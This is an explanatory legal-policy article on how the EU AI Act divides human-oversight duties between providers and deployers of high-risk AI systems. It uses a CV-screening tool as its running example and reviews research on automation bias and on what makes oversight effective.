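# Human oversight under the EU AI Act: gaps between provider and deployer duties

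## What the Act asks of providers and of deployers

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people for credit. One of those rules requires human oversight, which means that people must be able to follow what the system does, question its output and overrule it. The provider, which builds the system, must design it so that people can oversee it (Article 14), and the deployer, which uses the system, must assign suitable people to oversee it (Article 26).

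Legal scholars and policy bodies argue that the split leaves gaps. People over-rely on a system in workplaces that its provider does not run, there is no agreed test of whether oversight is "effective", and when oversight fails, it can be hard to say who was at fault. The two articles do not apply until December 2027, so no regulator or court has applied them yet, and the argument so far is about what the text means and what experiments suggest.

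### A product-safety law with two roles

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the Act as an extension of EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. Those rules make one identifiable party responsible for a product before it goes on sale. That party checks the product against the legal requirements (a conformity assessment), affixes the CE mark and may then sell it throughout the EU. The proposal gives this role to the provider, even if someone else designed the system, and lets the provider carry out the assessment itself for most uses outside regulated products. Users have fewer duties, which the Commission included largely because someone has to monitor how a system performs in real life.

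The adopted Act keeps this structure but calls the user a deployer. The definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The provider also sets the system's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and many other duties refer to that purpose.

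A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be, or be a safety component of, a type of product that is listed in Annex I and must already undergo an outside conformity assessment by law, as many medical devices must. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education and credit.

For example, when a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to an employer, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The tool reads and ranks applications, and a recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to invite. The recruiter is the overseer, the person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, lists CV-screening tools among the employment uses in Annex III, so the high-risk duties cover both companies.

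### The provider's duty: Article 14

Article 14 begins by requiring that a high-risk system be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, does not define "effectively", and much of the argument about the Act depends on what that word means. Oversight under the article aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is partly meant to address risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

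Paragraph 3 then sets out two types of measure. The provider can rely on either or both, in keeping with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use:

- Measures that the provider builds into the system before sale, where this is technically feasible. The software firm might show the recruiter which parts of a CV drove its ranking, or hold back every rejection until the recruiter confirms it.
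- Measures that the provider identifies before sale and leaves to the deployer to carry out. The firm might tell the employer to have a recruiter reread a sample of the CVs that the tool ranked lowest.

The provider must identify both types of oversight measure. An employer using a recruitment tool can add its own safeguards, but Article 14 requires the software firm to work out what recruiters will need before the tool reaches its first customer.

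Paragraph 4 is the most concrete part. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits properly, and monitor its operation well enough to detect and address anomalies. The recruiter might need to know that the tool handles foreign qualifications badly.
- (b) Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output. The Act calls this automation bias and singles out systems that give recommendations for human decisions, which is what a CV ranking is.
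- (c) Interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools exist. A score of 80 could be a probability, a rank or a match against the job advertisement.
- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

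The software firm has much more control over some of these than over others. It can build and test a stop button. It can put an override function on the screen, but whether a junior recruiter feels free to use it depends on the employer. Awareness of automation bias depends on the person overseeing the system, whom the firm may never meet.

Article 14 directly regulates staffing only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), and not for other uses such as CV screening. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

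### The deployer's duty: Article 26

The employer's duties as a deployer are set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions for use. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. The article does not define any of these four terms. In the CV example, competence presumably means knowing both recruitment and the tool, and authority means that the recruiter can reject a ranking without asking a manager. Support could include time, technical help or backing from management.

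Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. On a natural reading, the software firm can call for a recruiter to reread low-ranked CVs, and the employer decides how many recruiters do this and how long they get. The text does not define the point at which an employer commits too few resources to meet paragraph 2.

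Paragraph 5 gives deployers three reporting duties of increasing urgency. They must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, pass information to the provider, which must also monitor systems already on the market. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system in line with the instructions may lead to a risk as defined in Article 79(1), it must without undue delay inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks compliance), and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a tool that filtered out applicants by ethnic origin could trigger this duty even if nobody was physically harmed.

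Suppose the tool works as the firm described, but the employer notices that its recruiters accept nearly every ranking. Whether the employer must tell the firm depends on what counts as "relevant" information, which Article 26 does not define.

### How the instructions for use join the two

The instructions for use, which the provider writes, connect the two sets of duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must be concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. They must include the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, and, where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output. Point 3(d) adds the human oversight measures from Article 14. The software firm therefore identifies a measure under Article 14(3) and writes it into the instructions under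 Article 13(3)(d), and the employer must follow it under Article 26(1). The employer's monitoring under Article 26(5) also depends on the instructions.

The staffing duty in Article 26(2) corresponds less closely to the provider's duties. Article 13 requires the provider to state the computational and hardware resources and the maintenance that the system needs, but has no equivalent item for human resources. If the provider treats training or reviewing time as an oversight measure, it would have to include it under point 3(d). Otherwise, it could plausibly omit from its instructions how many CVs one recruiter can sensibly check in a day, and the employer would have to work out the "necessary" level of competence and support by itself.

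The Act does not require the software firm and the employer to fill this gap by contract, though they can include terms on training or on sharing data about overrides in their sales contract. It does require contracts between providers and their suppliers. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies it with an AI model, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs in order to comply. If the software firm built its tool on another company's language model, it needs such an agreement with that company. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose model.

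Even where the Act requires parties to agree, it does not specify what they must exchange, beyond tying it to the state of the art and to the provider's compliance, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. Schnurr sees some merit in the flexibility but thinks the uncertainty could put off investment or make suppliers withhold their products. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported the series in which the paper appears. The paper is mainly about suppliers, but a written agreement between provider and deployer would probably raise the same question of how much detail is enough.

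For the CV-screening tool, the duties come out as follows.

| Matter | Software firm (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Make the tool one that people can effectively oversee (14(1)) | None |
| Oversight measures | Build them in, or identify them for the employer (14(3)), and describe them in the instructions (13(3)(d)) | Follow the instructions (26(1)) |
| The recruiter | Supply the tool so as to enable the five abilities (14(4)) | Assign someone with competence, training, authority and support (26(2)) |
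| Input data | Give specifications, when appropriate (13(3)(b)) | Ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls the data (26(4)) |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from use (72) | Monitor, report risks and incidents, suspend use if necessary (26(5)) |
| Logs | Explain how to collect, store and interpret them, where relevant (13(3)(f)) | Keep those under its control for at least six months, as a rule (26(6)) |
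| Job applicants | None under these articles | Tell them that it is using the tool on them (26(11)) |

The recruiter has no column because Articles 14 and 26 put duties on the provider and the deployer, and none on the overseer personally.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1) if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that resells the CV tool under its own brand would meet the first condition, and one that retrains it might meet the second.

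The change of purpose is perhaps the easiest to make by accident. Schnurr concludes that deploying a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot built on a large language model, in a high-risk area would likely count as a change of purpose. So an employer that uses a general chatbot instead of a specialist tool to rank applicants may take on every duty in the middle column of the table, including the Article 14 design duty, for a system it did not build.

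Such an employer is entitled to help from the original provider. Since July 2026, Article 25(2) has listed what that provider must supply where relevant: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the employer loses this entitlement if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, which a chatbot company can easily do in its terms.

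### Where the staffing duty came from

The deployer's duty to assign competent overseers was not in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. Article 29 of the proposal, the forerunner of Article 26, required users to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. It mentioned oversight only to preserve the user's "discretion" in organising its resources to implement the provider's measures. The words "competence, training and authority" appear in the proposal's recital 48, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, as something that the *provider's* measures should guarantee, where appropriate.

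During the three years of negotiation before the Act was adopted in June 2024, the phrase moved into a binding article, with "support" added, and the duty moved to the deployer. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the member states' compromise text, added provisions to Articles 13 and 14 to help providers and users cooperate. The European Parliament (2024) adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023.

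The provider's duty became somewhat weaker over the same period. In the proposal, oversight measures had to enable overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. In the adopted text, the measures must enable them to "properly understand" only the relevant ones. The change seems sensible, since few people could claim to fully understand a modern AI system, but it requires slightly less of providers, while deployers now have a duty that the Commission had not proposed.

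### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Act changed again on 27 July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The regulation changes when Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply and, to some extent, what they apply to. It does not change their wording, as shown by the full text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

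The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months, which implies earlier dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Systems on the market before the new dates mostly stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. A private employer could apparently keep using a CV tool put on the market in early 2027 with no duty under Article 26, provided the software firm doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

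The Omnibus could also change the balance between the two duties for some regulated products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product legislation that protects people at least as well may apply instead of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles include Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer could follow sectoral rules on oversight design while its customers remain under the AI Act's staffing duty. The change for machinery is larger, because the Omnibus moves it to a part of Annex I where neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly.

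Article 4, on AI literacy, also has a new wording and, unlike the high-risk duties, already applies. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support the development of AI literacy among the staff who work with it, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. This fits a little awkwardly with Article 26(2), which requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have the necessary competence. An employer that sends its recruiters on a general AI course may well satisfy Article 4, but from December 2027 it will also need to know whether the particular recruiter overseeing its CV tool is competent to do so. The Commission's guidelines, which under the amended Article 96 are to cover Articles 14 and 26, will be the first official indication of what that competence involves.

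## Automation bias: the provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

To oversee a CV-screening tool competently, a recruiter must be able to disagree with it. Psychologists call the failure to do so automation bias, and first described it in aviation, long before current AI systems. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties.

### What counts as automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) gives no benchmark for over-reliance, and a recruiter who accepts nearly everything from an accurate tool may be right to do so. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), a paper on AI in haematology, offers a benchmark under which people over-rely when they defer to the system even though their independent judgement would have led them to a different and correct conclusion. The recruiter may err by following a wrong ranking, or by missing a problem, such as a gap in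 a CV, because the tool did not flag it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a system's output even when it is more accurate than a person. It often develops after people see an algorithm make a mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) uses two rates to help separate these tendencies from justified trust. Undercorrection is the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, and overcorrection is the share of correct outputs that a person rejects. A recruiter whose trust is justified scores low on both. If an employer knows only that its recruiters accept 95% of rankings, it can't tell whether they are biased, because it doesn't know how many of those rankings were wrong.

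Even a high rate of undercorrection does not prove automation bias, since the recruiter might have made the same mistake without the tool. A stricter method is to record people's judgement before they see the advice and count how often they switch from a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

Researchers also measure how far advice moves people, whether or not the advice is right. This "weight of advice" is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. If a recruiter would give a candidate 40 points, the tool gives 80 and the recruiter settles on 60, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is independent and well intentioned, and that people on average give it only about 0.3.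 So a recruiter can move a long way towards the tool's score without being biased.

### The mismatch argument

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act gives responsibility for automation bias to a party that controls only some of its causes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Act explicitly requires only providers to do something about automation bias.
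2. When overseers over-rely on a system, they do so in the deployer's organisation.
3. The deployer controls many of the causes, including workload, training and accountability for outcomes.
4. The legal division of responsibility therefore does not match the causes.

The claim about the text is correct, as Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier also found little in the legislative history to explain why the Act mentions only this cognitive bias. But the provider's duty can affect the workplace through the instructions for use, for instance if the software firm sets a daily limit on CVs per recruiter. The firm has a commercial reason not to set a low limit, because the tool would then save its customers less money.

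The bias occurs at the deployer almost by definition, since the deployer assigns the overseers. (A company that builds and uses its own tool has both roles, so the mismatch does not arise.) But where the bias occurs is weak evidence of who caused it. For example, a confusing screen designed by the software firm can mislead recruiters at the employer's office. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about causes.

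Laux and Ruschemeier draw on psychological research for that claim. The provider controls the interface, the information it shows and the content of the instructions. The deployer has more influence over tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and whether people are held accountable for the results. It can also select overseers for traits such as conscientiousness. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that they are assuming these factors also apply to AI oversight.

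*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports their emphasis on the workplace, calling oversight an organisational design problem before an interface one. A provider could nevertheless build in some of the book's remedies, such as asking for the person's own judgement before showing the recommendation, or showing a range instead of a single number. Other remedies are for the deployer, such as allowing enough time for deliberation, auditing a sample of cases where people agreed with the system, and making sure that overriding it does not harm their careers. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on CVs processed per hour has a reason to accept the system's ranking regardless of how the interface is designed.

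Some causes are harder to assign to the provider or the deployer. According to the haematology paper, the bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. The employer decides how much time recruiters get, but a system may seem authoritative partly because it has official approval. The CE mark that the Act requires could therefore make overseers trust the system a little more, though the paper does not test this.

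### Experiments on the causes

Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure, which the deployer controls in most workplaces. In their online experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from a working AI model. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

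The experts performed better overall with the AI. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate, and the experts relied more on the AI in general when time was limited. Experts with more professional experience relied on it less.

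This is decent evidence that time and staffing matter, though from a small sample. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency in a task on which pathologists often disagree. In other research, some studies found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they rely on it less.

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of making reviewers type in the correct value whenever they mark a figure as wrong, a requirement that a provider would usually control. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure. Participants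 were randomly assigned either to correct the figures they marked as wrong or only to mark them.

Participants who had to type in a correction marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more of the wrong ones. A CV tool that asks recruiters for reasons only when they override a ranking would likewise make disagreeing more work than agreeing, even if the software firm meant it as a safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for a documented reason for agreement as well, which would even out the effort, but Beck and colleagues did not test this.

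However, accuracy was slightly higher with the typing requirement (68%) than without it (66%), because participants who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures. The difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort mainly changed which mistakes people made. Whether this is good or bad depends on how often the tool is right, and a commercial CV tool would presumably be wrong less often than four times in seven.

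The experiment also examined two factors that an employer could influence. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was too small or seemed out of reach. But participants who had reported more favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong figures. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions, which suggests that knowledge matters too. No group worked without the supposed AI, so the experiment did not measure how many of these errors people would have made alone.

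Results from crowdworkers may also be a poor guide to how professionals behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that found bias used workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive to check the output explains much of the bias in earlier studies. If so, a recruiter who has to work with the new hires may be less at risk than these experiments imply. But the studies also differ in other ways, and the pathologists showed some bias on a task that was part of their job.

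Some evidence from real decisions also suggests that reliance can fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. Whether that was a healthy correction or algorithm aversion depends on how good the recommendations were.

The experiments support the view that the software firm and the employer each control some causes of automation bias. They do not show that the employer's causes matter more, because neither Beck and colleagues nor Rosbach and colleagues compared the two directly.

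### Whether Article 26 already covers the deployer

Laux and Ruschemeier themselves offer one reply to the mismatch argument, which is that deployers already have a duty to deal with the causes of automation bias they control. Working out what competence, training and support are "necessary" under Article 26(2) requires looking at Article 14, which treats awareness of automation bias as part of oversight. Deployers should therefore have to enable that awareness to the extent that they control the relevant causes. They consider this reading plausible.

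It seems fairly secure for training, which Article 26(2) mentions. An employer that never told its recruiters about over-reliance would struggle to argue that it had given them the necessary training. It is more doubtful for workload, which would have to count as "support". Article 26(3) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A regulator could reply that this freedom concerns how the employer complies, and does not allow it to give one recruiter 500 CVs a day. The employer could answer that lawmakers rewrote its staffing duty during the negotiations and did not mention automation bias there. It is hard to predict who would win.

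In 2025, Laux and Ruschemeier thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon, and proposed solving the problem through harmonised standards. They argued that these standards should refer to current research on how people interact with AI, including biases other than automation bias, and ideally hold both providers and deployers responsible. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act a year later, but not on this point.

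The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Standards may also be unable to do all that Laux and Ruschemeier want. A high-risk system that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover, which mainly helps its provider. A standard could specify which measures against automation bias the software firm should build in or recommend, but it could hardly give the employer a duty that Article 26 does not contain.

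### Printed warnings and over-correction

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty to enable awareness as a duty to notify. The software firm could easily add a sentence to its instructions warning recruiters not to rely too much on the ranking. If the recruiters carried on as before, applicants whom the tool wrongly ranked low would lose out, and the employer would miss good candidates.

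In their view, a warning that has no effect does not satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They read it as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely. However, Article 14(4)(b) mentions only awareness of the bias, not its reduction. Recruiters who are well aware of the bias may still have it, and a lighter workload could reduce it without making them more aware of it. Neither Beck and colleagues nor Rosbach and colleagues tested a warning, so their experiments do not show how much one would help.

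Providers could also make users distrust a tool too much. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine, so the software firm may prefer a design that encourages recruiters to doubt the tool, for instance by frequently warning them that a ranking may be unreliable. Recruiters could then systematically over-correct. The wrong decisions would harm the employer, which would also lose some of the benefit of the tool, and applicants whom the tool had ranked correctly could lose an interview.

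In an invented example, a tool assesses 100 applicants and gets 10 wrong. A recruiter who catches four of the errors and changes nothing else leaves six. After the firm adds its messages, the recruiter catches seven of the errors but also overturns nine of the 90 correct assessments. That leaves three of the tool's errors and adds nine by the recruiter, for a total of 12. When a tool is right 90% of the time, a rise of one percentage point in overcorrection cancels out a fall of nine points in undercorrection.

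This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but the Act may not. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias could reflect a choice to tolerate some human error as long as people, not AI systems, keep the power to decide. They also point out that a provider could design its system to anticipate both kinds of mistake and minimise their expected cost, though Article 14(4)(b) does not require this.

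### Systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply if the provider can show that its system is not high-risk in the first place. Article 6(3) allows this for a system whose use appears in Annex III if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task
- (b) improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
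- (c) detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless there is proper human review
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Before selling a system, the provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing their data to evaluate personal aspects of them, such as their performance at work.

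Laux and Ruschemeier object that this reasoning overlooks automation bias. A provider may say its system only supports a human decision, but people may still over-rely on it, and it is hard to prove that the system did not influence them. The duty to enable awareness of the bias doesn't help, because it applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. They propose that providers should have to address Article 14(4)(b) explicitly in the self-assessment.

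The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a human to be involved. Human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so it does not affect whether the use falls under Annex III. It can, however, help to show that one of the four conditions for exemption applies. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, summarises this as there being no human-in-the-loop exemption.

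The draft also treats scoring or ranking input as more than a narrow procedural task, and producing a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case as more than preparing the assessment. The CV-ranking tool would therefore fail both conditions, and it would very likely also count as profiling. If a provider splits a system into modules that together influence a decision, the Commission would assess them as a whole. Providers must document and register every exemption, and market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system and penalise a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

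This answers much of the objection in the cases where automation bias seems most likely. But the draft guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation ended on 23 July 2026 after an extension, according to Secure Privacy (2026). The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year but does not appear to have published one by early December.

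The draft also does not adopt Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal. The self-assessment must describe the intended purpose, explain why the use falls under Annex III, identify the condition that applies and explain why the system does not profile people. It need not address how people are likely to treat the output. For condition (c), the draft requires a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review. But once a system is exempt, its deployer has no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent reviewer or give that person enough time.

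Data Protection Report notes that under the draft, CV parsers, which turn applications into structured data, could qualify for the exemption. Suppose an exempt parser leaves out a foreign degree, and a busy recruiter reads only the parsed version and rejects the applicant. The recruiter has over-relied on the software, but neither the provider's duty to enable awareness of automation bias nor the employer's duty to assign a competent overseer would apply.

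## What makes oversight effective, and who can bring it about

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which takes more than resisting over-reliance. A recruiter free of automation bias can still oversee a hiring tool poorly, for example because a manager always reinstates the tool's ranking. The Act does not define "effective", so scholars have proposed their own accounts of it.

### Two accounts of effective oversight

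Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, organises the Act's requirements around three markers in a 2026 commentary. Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, which summarises her chapter, lists them as the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system and their working environment. For the CV-screening tool, these would roughly be whether the recruiter can reject a ranking, knows what a score of 80 means and has time to think about it.

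Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
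- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone whose task is so dull that their mind wanders lacks it.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly fails this condition.

Fink's markers of authority and comprehension are close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. The accounts differ more over the workplace, which Fink treats as a separate marker, while Sterz and colleagues treat workplace factors such as job design and time pressure as causes that help or hinder their four conditions. Fink's account makes the deployer's role harder to overlook, but the four conditions seem more useful for working out why a particular overseer failed, partly because they include motives.

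Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given use requires. A market surveillance authority could base its questions on the four conditions, but it would have to decide for itself when the answers are good enough.

### Who can bring about each condition

Both parties have to act to give the recruiter causal power. The software firm builds the override function, and the employer has to make sure that using it has an effect. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to let people influence a system. A stop button that doesn't work is a pseudo-option that the firm has to fix, but only the employer can stop its staff from ignoring the recruiter's decisions.

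Suppose the employer gives one recruiter 400 CVs in an eight-hour day, which is 72 seconds each, and overriding a ranking takes two minutes because a manager has to approve it. The override button works, but a recruiter who used it often wouldn't get through the CVs in time, so the firm's design work achieves very little. Another employer may instead give its recruiter a whole afternoon and full authority, but if the tool displays only its shortlist, the recruiter can't add back anyone it left out.

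A lack of real options may also change how overseers see their role. In an experiment involving a drone crash, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. It seems plausible that they would also pay less attention to the next case, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Epistemic access also depends on both parties. The firm knows the tool's error rates and typical failures, while the employer knows the vacancy and can choose a recruiter who understands the field. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which can matter as much. For example, a recruiter may know what a score means without knowing that the tool never read the second page of the CV.

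Self-control depends mainly on the deployer, which sets working hours and decides whether someone reviews rankings all day. The provider can help by letting overseers slow the output down or by selecting the cases that most need review. Fitting intentions depend almost entirely on the deployer. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These roles conflict if the manager can correct an unfair shortlist only by adding people who look less suitable on paper, and changing the interface will not resolve that conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, suggests that satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions.

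Articles 14 and 26 do not mention the overseer's motives. Sterz and colleagues note that the Act's fines encourage compliance, but the provider or deployer would pay any fine for breaching these articles, so fines would affect the motives of an overseer, such as a recruiter, only indirectly.

All five abilities in Article 14(4) require something from both the provider and the deployer. The table uses the CV tool as its example and follows Sterz and colleagues in linking abilities to conditions.

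| Ability | Condition | Provider's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Epistemic access | Explain known limits, flag anomalies | Train the recruiter, allow time for monitoring |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control | Ask for the recruiter's view before showing the score | Train the recruiter, limit the workload |
| (c) Interpret the output | Epistemic access | Explain what the score measures | Choose someone who knows the job on offer |
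| (d) Disregard or override | Causal power, self-control | Build the function | Give authority and time, act on the result |
| (e) Interrupt the system | Causal power, self-control | Build a safe stop | Permit its use, have a manual process ready |

### When 75% may be fair

Overseers also need to know what counts as a bad output, and for fairness neither party can fully settle that. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with an example from the psychologist Markus Langer and two colleagues. A provider sets its own test of fairness for a tool that selects people for interview: the selection rate for a minority group must be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. It tells the deployer that it expects the tool to pass. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get an interview:

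- Selection rate for women: 3/10 = 0.30
- Selection rate for men: 4/10 = 0.40
- Ratio: 0.30/0.40 = 75%

The result is unfair by the provider's test, but the recruiter or the recruiter's supervisor may not consider the number enough evidence. The four men and three women may have been the seven strongest applicants.

The groups are also so small that interviewing one more woman would raise the ratio from 75% to 100%. If the employer has exactly seven interview slots, no selection can pass the test for both groups, because the most even split, four to three, gives a ratio of 75%, below the 80% threshold. If 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men were invited, the ratio would still be 75%, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

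Meeting the provider's threshold doesn't guarantee legality either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the overseer has to protect applicants' fundamental rights, and so must consider EU non-discrimination law and need not adhere to the provider's statistic. Judges applying that law have so far relied more on context and intuition than on statistics to decide whether there is an initial case of discrimination. A tool that marked one woman down for a career break after childbirth could discriminate unlawfully even if four women and four men got interviews.

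The software firm can calculate the ratio and display a warning when it falls. The employer has to provide someone who knows enough law to interpret the warning and has the authority to act on it. The employer also has to have somebody look at the totals, since a recruiter who sees one application at a time would never notice the 75%.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Better-prepared overseers won't help much if people are generally bad at the task. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that they take for granted that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, people are prone to automation bias and algorithm aversion, and remedies such as training and confidence scores have had inconsistent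 effects. Organisations also often adopt a system to get better decisions than their staff make, then ask the same staff to correct it.

Green's second objection is that oversight policies do harm when they fail, because they give a false sense of security and legitimise faulty tools. Green therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

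The second stage doesn't suit a private employer very well, but the first could. In that stage, the employer would not use the CV tool until someone had shown that recruiters can catch its mistakes. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, also want institutions to do more. They value human overseers for the empathy and attention to individual circumstances they can bring, but conclude that the Act only partly supports that role. Their reasons include its division of duties between providers and deployers and its lack of provisions on organisational oversight.

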